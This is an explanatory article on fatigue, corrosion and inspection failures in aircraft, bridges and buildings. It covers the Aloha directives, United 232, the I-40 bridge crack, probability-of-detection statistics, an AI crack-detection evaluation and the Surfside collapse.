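Boeing sent these instructions to airlines as service bulletins, which are recommendations. The FAA can make a bulletin legally binding in the United States by issuing an airworthiness directive for a particular aircraft type or part. It issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. The directive lists the aircraft it covers, the work required and the deadline, and often refers to the manufacturer's bulletin for the method. An airline may not fly an aircraft that has missed the deadline. Anything in the bulletin that the directive leaves out remains voluntary.

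The 1987 bulletin covered lap joints at six positions on each side of the fuselage, but the directive covered only the highest pair, S-4 left and right. An FAA employee later testified that the agency had chosen them because they were statistically the most likely to crack, and because inspecting more joints would have been a great deal of work. But cracks had already appeared on other aircraft at S-10 right and S-14 right, and Aloha had found a 7.5-inch (190 mm) crack at S-10 left on another of its 737s. The NTSB named the directive's narrow scope as a contributing factor.

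The compulsory inspection did not work well either. In November 1987 Aloha's inspectors saw cracks in S-4R, and mechanics repaired two places. Staff said they had also checked the remaining rivets by eddy current, but the maintenance records contained no entry for this. The five cracks that investigators later measured were already about 2.3 to 3.3 mm long that November. When Aloha's inspectors examined the aircraft after the accident, they reliably found cracks longer than 2 mm.

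The directive called for a close visual inspection of about 1,300 rivets, and an eddy current inspection of about 360 more in any panel with a defect. Inspectors worked on scaffolding or on top of the fuselage, sometimes roped to the hangar rafters. Aloha did most of its maintenance at night, between one day's flights and the next. According to records, the inspector who found the S-4R cracks had received two hours of formal training in methods such as eddy current.

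Aloha's main structural inspection also came too late. The airline scheduled it every 15,000 flight hours, which seemed more cautious than Boeing's recommended 20,000. But Aloha's aircraft made about three flights an hour, so 15,000 hours meant 45,000 flights, compared with the 30,000 that Boeing assumed in 20,000 hours. The airline also divided the inspection into 52 packages spread over eight years, so nobody assessed the whole aircraft at once, and corrosion had years to develop in the salty island air. After the accident, inspectors found bulging skin, popped rivets or flaking paint along the joints of almost every 737 in the fleet.

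### The 1998 amendment

After the Aloha accident, the FAA required corrosion-control programmes for airliners and issued a series of directives on fuselage joints. Changing the design rule took ten years, and the FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) added two requirements for new aircraft types.

The first concerned the inspection threshold, the time of the first special inspection. Manufacturers had usually set it by predicting when cracks would begin, based on tests and experience. The FAA proposed that they instead assume a part left the factory with a flaw and calculate how fast it would grow, as the Air Force did. Manufacturers argued that doing this for every part would add a great deal of inspection for little extra safety.

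The final rule limited the requirement to structure with a single load path and to fail-safe structure where the manufacturer cannot show that normal maintenance will reveal a break before the remaining members fail. A spar like the one on G-BEBP, the Dan-Air 707, would fall in the second group. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, then asked the FAA to move the requirement into its guidance. The FAA refused because manufacturers do not have to follow guidance.

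The second requirement was evidence from full-scale fatigue tests that widespread fatigue damage would not occur within the design service goal, the period of use the aircraft is designed for. Until the test is complete, no aircraft of the type may exceed half the number of flights simulated on the test article.

Manufacturers already routinely ran full-scale tests, but one commenter objected that these tests had never predicted widespread damage that later occurred in service. The FAA disagreed, but conceded that even a test of two lifetimes could not rule out such damage.

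The FAA estimated that the test would cost about $87.5 million for a 162-seat design, and that the rule as a whole would cost $120 million for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. It put the loss from one crash with no survivors at about $346 million, so preventing one such crash would more than cover the cost of the rule.

### Repairs and the limit of validity

The inspection programmes still often left out repairs and covered only the structure that left the factory. A repair can create new places for cracks to start or hide existing cracks. In 1985 the rear pressure bulkhead of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747, the wall that closes the back of the cabin, failed years after workers had repaired it incorrectly. Fatigue cracks had grown unseen at the repair. The escaping air destroyed much of the tail fin and the hydraulic systems, and 520 of the 524 people on board died.

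In 2005 the FAA required airlines to have inspection programmes for large airliners that took account of repairs and alterations. Airlines often lacked the data to do this because the manufacturers owned it. The Federal Register's *Damage Tolerance Data for Repairs and Alterations* (2007) therefore required manufacturers, and companies with approved alterations, to supply it. They had to list the parts in which fatigue could lead to catastrophe, set inspections for the repairs and alterations they had published, and explain how to evaluate any other repair.

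The 1998 rule also left open what should happen after an aircraft passed its design service goal. By then, the oldest aircraft of 11 models had already passed theirs. A later rule introduced a limit of validity, the number of flights or hours up to which the manufacturer has shown that widespread fatigue damage is unlikely. Airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond this limit, where the test evidence no longer supports the maintenance programme.

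According to the FAA's 2011 guidance, inspection alone cannot manage widespread damage, which is certain to develop if an aircraft flies for long enough without intervention. Cracks at many sites are usually too small at first for normal methods to find reliably. Manufacturers must therefore identify the structure at risk, such as long rows of similar rivets under similar stress, and test it at full scale. They usually then take the test article apart to look for cracks, or load it to measure its residual strength. If the structure would not last until the proposed limit, they can choose a lower limit or require airlines to modify or replace parts in time. The FAA accepts extra inspections as a supplement to these changes, but not as a substitute.

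The limit brings back part of the safe-life approach, since operators must retire an aircraft at a fixed age even if inspectors have found nothing wrong. But a manufacturer can extend the limit with more evidence, usually from further full-scale testing.

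## United 232 and the I-40 bridge: cracks that inspectors missed

The inspection intervals described so far depend on inspectors usually finding a crack once it is large enough to detect. In 1988 an inspector passed a jet engine part with a crack about five times as long as the shortest one the inspection method could reveal in good conditions. The part broke the following year, and United Airlines Flight 232 crashed as a result. In Memphis, inspectors missed a crack in the Interstate 40 bridge every year from 2016 to 2020, although the crack is visible in a photograph taken from the river below.

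### The fan disk of United 232

On 19 July 1989 a United DC-10 was cruising between Denver and Chicago when the fan disk of its tail engine burst. The disk was a 300-pound (136 kg) titanium wheel that held the large blades at the front of the engine. The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems with separately routed pipes, and any one of them could power the flight controls. The debris disabled all three. The crew steered to Sioux City, Iowa, using the thrust of the two remaining engines, but the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died, one of them 31 days later.

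The Los Angeles Times' *Iowa Air Crash Laid to Metallurgical Flaw* (1989) traced the defect to a Nevada plant that had made the titanium 19 years earlier. The defect was hard alpha, a patch of titanium that has become brittle by absorbing too much nitrogen or oxygen. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), the patch lay on the surface of the bore, the hole through the middle of the disk. General Electric finished the disk in December 1971 without detecting the defect, and a fatigue crack later grew from it.

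The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) lists six inspections of the disk, in 1972, 1973, 1976, 1978, 1982 and February 1988, five of them at United's engine shop in San Francisco. Each time, an inspector checked the disk with fluorescent dye penetrant and accepted it. At the last inspection, the crack was almost half an inch (about 12 mm) long on the surface, and penetrant can reveal cracks of 2.5 mm in good conditions. The disk had made 14,743 flight cycles by then, and it broke 760 cycles later.

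No later inspection was likely to catch the crack. Six inspections in 14,743 cycles is an average of one every 2,460, but the crack took only 760 to grow from 12 mm to fracture. Even the 1988 inspection happened because the engine was in the shop for corrosion in another part.

The NTSB could not say for certain why the inspector missed the crack, but one possibility was that nobody expected one in the bore. Inspectors using penetrant usually found flaws around the rim of these disks, near the blade slots, and rarely in the bore. United's instructions called the bore a critical area, but the inspector may have given it only a quick look.

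United's inspection programme complied with federal rules, and the airline selected and trained inspectors the way the rest of the industry did. Inspectors generally worked alone with little supervision, and the process had few ways to catch one person's mistake. The NTSB therefore found that the probable cause was United's failure to allow adequately for human limitations in its inspection and quality control. It recommended more automated inspection and a "second set of eyes" for critical parts, such as rotating engine components.

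Penetrant inspection failed again in 1996, when a fan hub broke on a Delta Air Lines jet. The Flight Safety Foundation (1998) reports that the NTSB blamed Delta's inspection for missing a detectable fatigue crack. The crack had started where drilling damaged the metal during manufacture.

### The I-40 bridge

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi between Memphis, Tennessee, and West Memphis, Arkansas. It opened in 1973 and has two arched main spans, each 274 m long. An arch pushes outwards at its ends, so a box-shaped steel girder along each side ties the ends together, like the string on a bow. If one of these tie girders breaks completely, engineers expect the span to fall.

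On 11 May 2021 an engineer from Michael Baker International, a contractor, noticed a gaping crack in a tie girder while inspecting the cables that hang from the arch. The contractor called 911, and the authorities closed the bridge for almost three months. Repairs and inspections cost about $10 million.

*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) describes a fractured girder that was still just holding. The paper's stress figures imply that the fracture had cut about 55% of the steel. The bridge's own weight had stressed the intact girder to 276 MPa, and it stressed the remaining steel to about 607 MPa, compared with a yield strength of at least 758 MPa. The full design traffic load would have raised the stress to roughly 730 MPa, or 96% of that minimum. This estimate ignores bending and any load that other parts of the bridge had taken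 over.

The fracture began at a welded joint that workers had repaired while making the girder. Hydrogen trapped in the repair welds cracked them, probably within hours. The two cracks were 171 mm and 203 mm long and hidden inside the girder, one of them reaching almost through the 35 mm side plate. Santosuosso and colleagues found no sign that they had grown by fatigue. They stayed the same size for years, and then the girder broke in three jumps:

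1. The lower crack ran down to the bottom plate and up into the second crack. Nothing showed on the outside, where about 5 mm of steel or less was still intact.
2. The second crack ran about 200 mm further up, and the steel that had hidden the cracks tore. This is probably the crack in the 2016 photograph.
3. After May 2019 the crack ran through the last 165 mm of the side plate and across the top plate.

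Santosuosso and colleagues think the jumps happened when cold weather and heavy traffic coincided. Cold increases the tension in the girder, and their gauges showed that an 11°C drop added about 18% of the design traffic load. A Paris-law calculation would not have predicted the jumps, because the law describes steady growth under repeated loads.

In 1982, Tennessee tested the bridge's welds with ultrasound and found a small, harmless-looking defect in this weld, but missed both large hidden cracks a few inches away. Tennessee's head of structures has no proof of the cause, but he favours the explanation that the repair had made the weld wider than usual, and the testers scraped off the paint and tested only where the drawings showed the weld (UALR Public Radio, *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge*, 2022).

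In 2011 FHWA advised states to check welds in tie girders made of this type of steel, unless they had already done so. Arkansas, which inspects the bridge, did not test the welds again, possibly because it had the 1982 results.

### What the reviews found

The Arkansas Department of Transportation (ARDOT) inspected the bridge every year, twice as often as the national standards usually require. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the same inspector missed the crack in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. Another inspector, who had never examined that part of the bridge, missed it in 2018. ARDOT dismissed the first inspector and gave the other more training.

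ARDOT's own review also blamed management. Managers had not acted when colleagues reported concerns about the dismissed inspector's work. The department's procedures called for rotating inspectors, and its records showed a different lead inspector from year to year, but the same man kept examining the same arch spans. Inspection reports often did not show who had examined which part, or when. A separate FHWA review made 18 recommendations but found that the programme complied with the rules.

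In ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*, the dismissed inspector said it was unsafe to bring the inspection platform within arm's length of the girder's outer side, where the crack was visible. If so, that side was not getting its yearly hands-on inspection, whatever the records showed.

He may not have been the first to miss it. UALR Public Radio mentions a 2014 photograph that also appears to show the crack, though the authorities had not verified it. ARDOT did not interview the inspectors from 2014 and 2015. A drone filmed the crack in May 2019, but the contractor was filming to inspect the cables and the upper part of the bridge, according to Roads & Bridges' *Arkansas DOT confirms failure in I-40 bridge inspection process*.

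### Measuring the probability of detection

Engineers can't tell from service records how often inspectors miss cracks, because the records contain only the cracks inspectors found. Instead, they test inspectors on specimens with known cracks of many lengths and record each attempt as a hit or a miss. AI researchers sometimes do something similar by planting defects in a model for auditors to find.

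They then fit a curve to the results. If L is the crack's full length and p is the chance of finding it, the usual formula is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁h(L)

where h(L) is either L or its logarithm, whichever fits better, and β₀ and β₁ are the values that make the observed hits and misses most likely. The chance is 50% where the right-hand side is zero and 90% where it equals ln 9, or about 2.2.

The Air Force's detectable size is the crack size that inspectors find 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. The confidence figure allows for luck in the trial. Suppose inspectors look for 29 cracks of the same length and find them all. If their true chance of finding each crack were 90%, they would do this 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), and less often if their chance were lower. The trial therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Finding 28 out of 28 would not be enough,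 because inspectors with a 90% chance would do that 5.2% of the time. A trial with one miss would need 46 cracks.

Engineers fit a curve of detection probability against crack length, then draw a lower limit from the most pessimistic curves that the data still allow. They read off the crack length at which this limit reaches 90%. A small trial puts the limit far below the fitted curve, which makes that length longer. Even with a good result, inspectors may still miss up to one in ten cracks of that length.

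### How well bridge inspectors do

Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at Purdue University for the Indiana transport department, reported in *Probability of detection study for visual inspection of steel bridges*. They believed it was the first statistically significant study of its kind in the United States. Snyder, Whitehead and colleagues describe a simulated bridge built from painted and weathering steel girders with realistic defects. Working bridge inspectors examined it by eye in 30 hands-on inspections, using ordinary access equipment.

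The Purdue curve has β₀ = −0.498 and β₁ = 0.0194, with L in millimetres. The chance of detection reaches 50% at 0.498/0.0194, or 26 mm, and 90% at (2.197 + 0.498)/0.0194, or 139 mm. That 90% length is slightly longer than the longest crack in the trial, which was about 137 mm. The curve is wrong for very short cracks, since it gives a 38% chance of finding a crack of zero length. In the tough sheet from the first section, a crack became critical at 78 mm. The Purdue inspectors would have missed about one in four cracks of that length.

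These are averages over all the inspectors. According to a research proposal published by the Transportation Pooled Fund, no systematic test exists for measuring how well a particular inspector finds cracks, so a bridge owner cannot know whether an inspection has reduced the risk as much as expected. ARDOT's staff had doubts about one inspector, but the department had no detection rate for that inspector.

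### The same measure applied to AI

In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (August 2026), Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues measured an image-recognition neural network in the same way. They trained it on photographs from routine bridge inspections and tested it on 239 others in which inspectors' marks showed the crack's length. They compared the result with the Purdue curve and with a curve, based partly on expert opinion, that the certification company DNV GL recommends for offshore structures. The figures below come from the formulas for the network and the two curves.

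| Inspection | Length found 50% of the time | Length found 90% of the time | Chance of finding a 50 mm crack | Chance of finding a 300 mm crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue inspectors | 26 mm | 139 mm | 62% | over 99%, beyond the trial's range |
| DNV GL's curve for visual inspection | 37 mm | 372 mm | 57% | 88% |
| AI on photographs | 9 mm | 117 mm | 81% | 95% |

The crack length found 90% of the time differs far more between the two curves for human inspectors than between the AI and the Purdue inspectors. For cracks shorter than about 150 mm, the AI did better than both human curves. To reach these detection rates, Kompanets and colleagues set the program to report anything that looked even slightly like a crack, and it raised false alarms in about 20% of the images. They accept this because a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm.

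The program's performance depended heavily on image resolution. By their formula, the crack length that it finds 90% of the time is about 20 mm at 17 pixels per millimetre, 160 mm at 3 and 370 mm at 1.5. They conclude that a drone with a typical camera has to fly within about 3 m of the steel to do better than a human inspector.

The comparison also favours the AI, because human inspectors had already found every crack in the test photographs, whereas the Purdue inspectors had to search a structure. The marks drawn on the steel to show each crack's length may also have helped the program. The test therefore cannot show how many cracks the program would catch that people overlook, which is what a bridge owner would most want to know.

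### Why a second inspection may not help

If inspections are independent, two that each find 90% of cracks, as under the Air Force's rule, together miss one crack in 100 (0.1 × 0.1). Two that each find 50% together miss one in four, and it takes seven such inspections to miss fewer than one in 100.

Independence means that a crack missed once is no harder to find the next time than any other crack. Suppose instead that five of every 100 cracks are in places where inspectors never look, and that each inspection finds 90 of the other 95. Each inspection still finds 90% of all the cracks. The first misses ten, and the second finds nearly all of the five that are in places inspectors check. Together they miss about five in 100, and more inspections would hardly change that.

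The I-40 bridge shows that real inspections can be far from independent. When the crack became visible, it was probably about 650 mm long on the outer face of the girder. On DNV GL's curve, the more pessimistic one for cracks that long, an inspector has a 94% chance of seeing it. Five independent inspections would all miss it about once in a million times. More likely, the inspections shared a fault, and the chance of finding this crack was low every year.

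The inspections were not independent, partly because the same inspector examined the spans in four of the five years. If he did not look closely at the outer face in 2016, he probably did not do so in 2017 either. ARDOT now bars the same person from inspecting a large bridge twice in a row. But a different inspector missed the crack in 2018, so a new inspector is not always enough.

Repeating an inspection method leaves the same places unchecked, such as the inside of the Silver Bridge's eyebars. A different method can help because it usually misses different cracks. After the I-40 closure, crews scanned about 500 of the bridge's welds with ultrasound and reinforced 17 places where the welds looked weak. Santosuosso and colleagues recommend repeating the ultrasound about every ten years. Different methods can still miss the same crack, as happened when the F-111's manufacturer inspected a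 fitting with three of them.

The same expectations can affect inspections by different people using different methods. An inspector who knows that a part has passed before, or that nobody finds cracks in a certain place, will probably spend less time on it. At United, years of finding no cracks in bores may have made the next inspector less careful. The engineer who found the I-40 crack had come to look at the cables.

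Kompanets and colleagues suggest using their program alongside human inspectors. They cite a small study in which an inspector working alone found 60% of the cracks in concrete, and 90% with a program's help. The program helped the inspector find about three-quarters of the cracks missed when working alone. A program that missed the same cracks as the inspector would have added nothing, however high its own detection rate.

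## Surfside: corrosion in a building with almost no safety margin

The I-40 inspectors missed a crack that was visible from the river, but in 2018 an engineer found serious damage at Champlain Towers South, a 136-unit beachfront condominium in Surfside, Florida, and reported it to the owners. The middle and east parts of the building collapsed in the night on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people, before the owners had begun the main repairs.

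The building fell mainly because its pool deck had been too weak since construction in 1981, and no inspection interval is safe for a structure built that close to failure. Corrosion made up most of the damage the engineer found and probably determined when the building fell.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that investigates major building collapses, took five years to establish this. NIST (2026) presented its technical findings in June 2026, after examining about two dozen ways the collapse could have started.

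### How a column punches through a slab

Champlain Towers South was a flat-plate building, meaning its concrete floor slabs sat directly on columns, mostly without beams. The pool deck, one of these slabs, was at street level on the south side of the tower, next to a parking deck. The two decks formed the roof of the basement garage.

The stress in such a slab is highest around the columns. The slab's weight pushes down while the column pushes up. This bends the slab over the column and cracks it diagonally. Steel bars near the top of the slab limit how far the cracks open. If the load grows or the bars weaken, a crack can open so wide that its two faces no longer grip each other, and the connection suddenly loses most of its strength. Engineers call this punching shear because the column seems to have punched through the slab.

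A slab can stay up after one of its column connections has punched. It sags, and its load moves to the neighbouring columns, partly through bending and partly because the slab acts as a very flat arch. According to NIST, this happened twice in the pool deck. The connection at column K-13.1 most likely failed about three weeks before the collapse, and the neighbouring one at L-13.1 about one week before.

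### Three weeks of warning signs

People in the building noticed the effects of both failures. NIST reconstructed the sequence from interviews, photographs, alarm records and emergency calls.

| Time before the tower fell | What people or instruments recorded |
|---|---|
| About 3 weeks | A long crack in a planter wall on the pool deck, with one corner badly displaced. A gate nearby jammed because one side had dropped by less than half an inch (13 mm) |
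| About 1 week | The gate jammed again, with a drop of about an inch (25 mm). Old leaks in the garage ceiling dried up, and water ran down all four sides of column L-13.1, more of it each day |
| 17 hours | A gap between the planter and the deck, which looked the same six hours later |
| 9 hours | Water dripping through a crack in the garage ceiling, with the slab lower on one side. Six hours later it was pouring |
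| 8 to 9 minutes | Crackling noises that sounded like renovation work |
| 7 minutes | An unexplained trouble signal in the fire alarm's log |
| 6 minutes | The parking deck falling or already down. At 1:16 a.m. a resident called 911 to report an earthquake |
| 4 to 5 minutes | The pool deck falling one bay after another towards the tower |

The water had changed course because the deck around column L-13.1 had sunk into a funnel. Someone had also repaired the gate between its two failures, according to slides presented to NIST's advisory committee (Mitrani-Reiser and Bell, 2025, *Summary of the Champlain Towers South NCST Investigation Progress*). The repair dealt with a stuck gate, and nobody realised that the slab beneath it had lost a support.

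The dates are less certain than the sequence. A photograph taken 14 months earlier shows the planter undamaged, so based on the photographs alone, the first failure could have happened at any time in between. The early June date depends on a resident's memory of when the gate jammed, and the date of the second failure also depends mainly on what people remembered.

If the dates are right, the neighbouring connections kept the building standing for about three weeks. Under the rule of inspecting at half the available time, finding a punched connection would have required checking the deck about every ten days. No owner would do that without already suspecting that the deck was weak. An engineer who saw the signs in early June might still have prevented the deaths by evacuating the building and propping up the slab.

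### From the pool deck into the tower

The disaster would have been far smaller if only the pool deck had fallen. On the night of 24 June the failure spread from the two punched connections to others, and the south edge of the deck slipped off its supporting wall. NIST cannot say in exactly what order the connections failed, but it thinks every plausible order ends with the deck collapsing northwards as far as the face of the tower.

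Two concrete beams ran from the deck into the tower at columns K-9.1 and L-9.1. When the deck fell, it tore the beams out and took pieces of the joints with them. Each joint carried 13 storeys, and both had weaknesses from the original construction. The concrete at floor level was weaker than the concrete in the columns above and below it. Most of each joint also lacked ties, the steel hoops that stop a column's vertical bars from buckling outwards.

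A university team reproduced this step in the laboratory with two full-scale copies of the joint. They loaded each column with 650,000 pounds (about 295 tonnes), then broke the beam away. The joint lost strength, the vertical bars buckled and the column began to drop.

The real joints held for several minutes. The columns gave way at 1:22 a.m., and by the first video frame of the fall the roof had already dropped about 100 inches (2.5 m). An irregular pattern of hurricane shutters on the façade moved down without changing shape, so the columns must have failed below the third floor. The middle of the tower then collapsed from south to north and pulled the east part sideways. The east part swayed until its twelfth floor had moved about 21 inches (53 cm) to the west, and its lower columns broke. The west part survived because a concrete wall stopped the collapse along part of the boundary,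 and along the rest the falling slabs tore off before they could punch through the next row of columns.

In June 2025, investigators still had not ruled out that the tower failed first and brought down the deck (NIST, 2025). Later tests made this much less likely. One suspicion concerned the basement columns, where the ends of the steel bars overlapped too little. Mitrani-Reiser and Bell reported that replicas of these columns broke suddenly and explosively. The tower-first theory required a column to sink slightly and keep holding up the tower, which a column that broke this way could not have done.

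### Weak from the start

NIST puts most of the blame on two faults that were present before anyone moved in, and the larger was the design. A structural engineering firm checked the original drawings against the codes in force when the building went up. It found that the slab and its connections fell short in many places across the pool deck and part of the parking deck. In some places the design provided less than half the required strength. The codes themselves also had limitations.

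Under the American concrete code of the 1970s, designers had to design for loads 40 to 70% above those expected and count on only 85% of the calculated punching strength. A slab that just met the code could therefore carry about 1.65 to 2 times its expected load. A connection with half the required strength could carry only 0.8 to 1 times its expected load. The deck probably stood for 40 years because it rarely held the full load that designers have to allow for, and because concrete is often stronger than specified.

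The other original fault was that workers misplaced the steel. The drawings called for the top bars to lie ¾ inch (19 mm) below the surface, but in the pieces of deck that investigators recovered, the bars were generally about 2 inches (51 mm) down. Bars work best near the top of the slab, where bending stretches the concrete most. Workers had also spaced the bars near the columns 20 to 40% too far apart. Only two bars in each direction passed over one column, for example, although the drawings required four.

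Suppose a slab is 240 mm thick, has two layers of 16 mm bars, and rests on columns 400 mm square. Lowering the bars from 19 to 51 mm below the top surface reduces their working depth by 16%, from 205 to 173 mm. This cuts the area of concrete that resists punching by 20%, because that area is roughly the working depth times the perimeter of a square a little larger than the column. The wider spacing leaves 17 to 29% less steel in each metre of slab. Bending strength is roughly proportional to the amount of steel times its depth, so the two errors together reduce it by 30 to 40%. At Surfside, losses of this kind added to the shortfall in the drawings.

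Nobody knows whether the design engineer approved these changes or whether a building inspector saw them. NIST found no records from the original construction. NIST suggested that mandatory special inspections may give builders a false sense of security, because builders expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

### Loads that nobody had planned for

The building also carried more weight than its designers had allowed for. The builders put large planters that were not in the drawings on the pool deck, and for much of the building's life these held palm trees.

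Fifteen years after construction, the deck was leaking and its steel was rusting. In 1996 and 1997, the condominium association had contractors repair the concrete, take up most of the old tiles, lay a new waterproofing membrane, and cover it with sand and paving stones. The new surface was heavier, so a repair meant to stop the corrosion also reduced the deck's already small safety margin. Nobody seems to have checked whether the slab could carry the extra weight.

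### Eight copies of a connection

To estimate how close the deck was to failure in 2021, NIST compared the load on each connection and how far the slab had bent there (demand) with the load and bending at which the connection would fail (capacity).

The demand came from detailed computer models that included the cracking of the concrete, its slow shrinkage and deformation, and the corrosion of the bars. The capacity came partly from tests. A university laboratory built eight full-scale copies of a pool deck connection, each with part of a column and a piece of slab 10 feet 6 inches (3.2 m) square. The concrete contained stone from the Miami-area source that had probably supplied the original builders. The team put some slabs under a salt-water bath and ran an electric current through it until the top bars had corroded to a chosen degree. Eight hydraulic jacks around the edge then loaded each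 slab until it failed.

The investigators combined these results with critical shear crack theory, on which European codes base their punching rules. According to this theory, a connection fails when its diagonal crack reaches a critical width, and the width depends on the depth of the slab and on how far it has rotated, or tilted, near the column. In a widely used metric version, the punching strength is

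V = 0.75 × u × d × √f / (1 + 15ψd/(16 + g))

where u is the perimeter of the area that resists punching, d the working depth, f the strength of the concrete, ψ the rotation in radians and g the size of the largest stones in the concrete, in millimetres. For a depth of 173 mm and 16 mm stones, the bottom line of the formula is 1.81 at a rotation of 0.01 and 2.62 at 0.02. Doubling the rotation therefore reduces the strength by 31%.

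The formula helps explain how corrosion can bring down a slab whose load has not changed. Thinner bars stretch more under the same load, so the slab tilts further, the crack widens and the strength falls. NIST plotted the demand on each connection and its capacity as curves of load against rotation, and predicted failure where the two crossed, after allowing for uncertainty in both. Six pool deck connections were candidates for the first failure. K-13.1 had one of the lowest margins and was close to the damaged planter and gate.

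### Why the building fell in 2021

The deck stood for 40 years despite faults in its design and construction, so those faults do not explain why it failed when it did. NIST found no sudden event that could have set off the collapse, and concluded that long-term corrosion of the steel most likely removed the deck's remaining safety margin.

Several findings support this. Leaks and rust stains continued after the 1990s repairs. In some places the concrete contained enough chloride from salt to keep the steel corroding. The laboratory's tests and earlier published ones showed that moderate corrosion can considerably weaken a connection.

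But investigators recovered few bars from the most critical connections, so nobody has measured how badly the steel at K-13.1 had corroded. Bars from nearby parts of the deck showed moderate to heavy corrosion. The conclusion also depends partly on ruling out other causes, as the Comet inquiry's did.

In the years before the collapse, workers building a neighbouring tower, 87 Park, drove steel sheets into the ground about 9 feet (2.7 m) from Champlain Towers South's basement wall. Residents felt the vibrations and were worried. NIST used recordings made at the time, tests on the ground and computer models to estimate the shaking at the critical connections, and found it too weak to do damage. People can feel vibrations much weaker than those that harm even a fragile structure. NIST also ruled out sinkholes, foundation failure, hurricanes and the roof work under way in June 2021 as significant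 causes.

Concrete loaded almost to its limit can fail hours or days later without any increase in load. This might explain why the deck gave way on 24 June, some days after the second connection failed, and why the tower stood for several minutes after the deck fell. It does not explain why the building took 40 years to collapse.

### What the owners knew

Since the 1970s, Miami-Dade County had required an engineer to certify a building as safe when it was 40 years old, and every ten years after that. Champlain Towers South was due for this recertification in 2021. To prepare, the association hired an engineer, Frank Morabito, who surveyed the building in 2018.

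His October 2018 report described cracked and crumbling concrete in the garage. He also found that the waterproofing under the pool deck had failed, and warned that the concrete would deteriorate much faster unless the association replaced the waterproofing soon. He estimated that repairs would cost about $9 million, but did not warn that the building was in danger of collapse.

His survey recorded visible deterioration, but the most dangerous faults were not visible. Finding them would have required a strength calculation from the original drawings and a scan to locate the bars inside the slab. Either could have shown that the deck was too weak even with uncorroded steel.

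The owners argued about the repairs for more than two years. In April 2021 the association's president told them that the damage had become significantly worse. By then the bill had risen to $15 million, or about $110,300 per unit, according to Infobae's *¿Un desastre mortal puso fin al 'sueño' de los condominios en Florida?* (2026), and many owners said they could not pay. Florida did not require condominium boards to hold adequate savings, so many of them kept monthly fees low. Work on the roof had begun, but owners were not due to start paying for the main repairs until 1 July, a week after the collapse.

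Faster repairs might have helped. Contractors would have had to remove the paving to reach the waterproofing, which would have reduced the load on the deck. But if they had then laid a surface of the same weight over new waterproofing, the deck would have corroded more slowly and still had almost no margin.

### Florida's milestone inspections

Before the collapse, only two Florida counties required structural reviews of condominiums, and Infobae reports that enforcement was lax. In May 2022 the state introduced "milestone inspections" for condominiums of three or more storeys, due when a building is 30 years old and every ten years after that.

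An engineer or architect first examines the building visually. If they find substantial structural deterioration, a second phase follows, which may include cutting into the concrete or testing it in other ways. The owners must begin any necessary repairs within a year of the second report. Associations also need a reserve study every ten years, which estimates the remaining life and replacement cost of the roof, structure, waterproofing and other major items. Owners can no longer vote to skip saving for these.

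The law originally set the first inspection at 25 years for buildings within three miles of the coast. Since 2023 the general rule has been 30 years, and local authorities decide whether conditions such as salt water call for 25. In 2025 the legislature gave associations until the end of that year to complete their first reserve study. It also let them meet their reserve obligations with loans and pause contributions for up to two years to pay for repairs that a milestone inspection had found necessary.

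The reforms have made condominiums more expensive. Infobae describes an owner, Thereza Teixeira, who has paid $338 a month for structural repairs since 2023 and took on extra work to afford the payments. In the spring of 2026, her association asked for more money.

Under the new schedule, engineers would have inspected Champlain Towers South in 2011 and 2021. An engineer in 2011 would probably have seen leaks and rust, since these had continued after the repairs of the 1990s. But a milestone inspection is not meant to check whether a building meets the building code, so an engineer could do one properly without discovering that the design had half the required strength. The interval is also ten years for every building, no matter how fast it is deteriorating.

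NIST may recommend something stricter, but neither its recommendations nor its final report had appeared by early October 2026. The possible topics that Mitrani-Reiser and Bell listed in 2025 include recertification, the maintenance of jointly owned buildings, and sensors that monitor a structure continuously. The Miami Herald reported in June 2026 that the recommendations would cover building codes and condominium associations. NIST had postponed its draft report from 2025 to 2026, and it was still writing the final version when it announced its technical findings (NIST, 2026). For its advisory committee's meeting in late September, it promised only a progress update (NIST, 2026).

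### Why corrosion had no growth law here

To set an inspection interval for the pool deck, an engineer would have had to know how fast its steel was losing strength. Engineers have a rough law for the first stage of corrosion. Concrete is alkaline and protects the steel inside it until enough chloride has soaked in from the surface. In sound concrete, the time this takes is proportional to the square of the steel's depth. Bars 2 inches down would stay protected about seven times as long as bars at ¾ inch, so the misplacement that weakened the slab should also have delayed the corrosion of its steel.

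The concrete was porous and cracked, so it did not reliably protect the bars, and salty water could reach them through the cracks. Once the water reached the steel, the corrosion rate depended on moisture, salt and the state of the waterproofing, all of which varied from place to place. NIST examined hundreds of pieces of reinforcement from the decks and found everything from almost clean steel to heavy corrosion, sometimes along a single bar. Corrosion tended to be worse under the planters and wherever salty water collected.

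The age of such a slab is a poor guide to how much steel it has lost. A 16 mm bar that corrodes inward by 0.01 mm a year all the way round loses 5% of its cross-section in 20 years. At 0.05 mm a year, it loses 23%. Both bars could be in the same slab, and nobody can see either without breaking the concrete open. Rust also loosens the bar's grip on the concrete and cracks the concrete around it, so the slab's strength does not fall in proportion to the loss of steel.

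### Where corrosion does have an interval: pipes and pressure vessels

Refineries and chemical plants also have to manage corrosion, and they can often calculate an interval. The steel walls of their pipes and pressure vessels become thinner, and an inspector can measure the thickness with ultrasound from the outside, usually while the plant is running. Engineers also know the thickness a wall needs, because pressure sets it. For a thin cylinder it is roughly

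t = pr/S

where p is the pressure, r the radius and S the stress that the design code allows. A vessel with a radius of 750 mm at a pressure of 1.5 MPa, in steel with an allowable stress of 140 MPa, needs a wall about 8.0 mm thick.

The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, publishes the inspection codes that many of these plants follow. The remaining life is the spare thickness divided by the corrosion rate:

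remaining life = (measured thickness − required thickness) / corrosion rate

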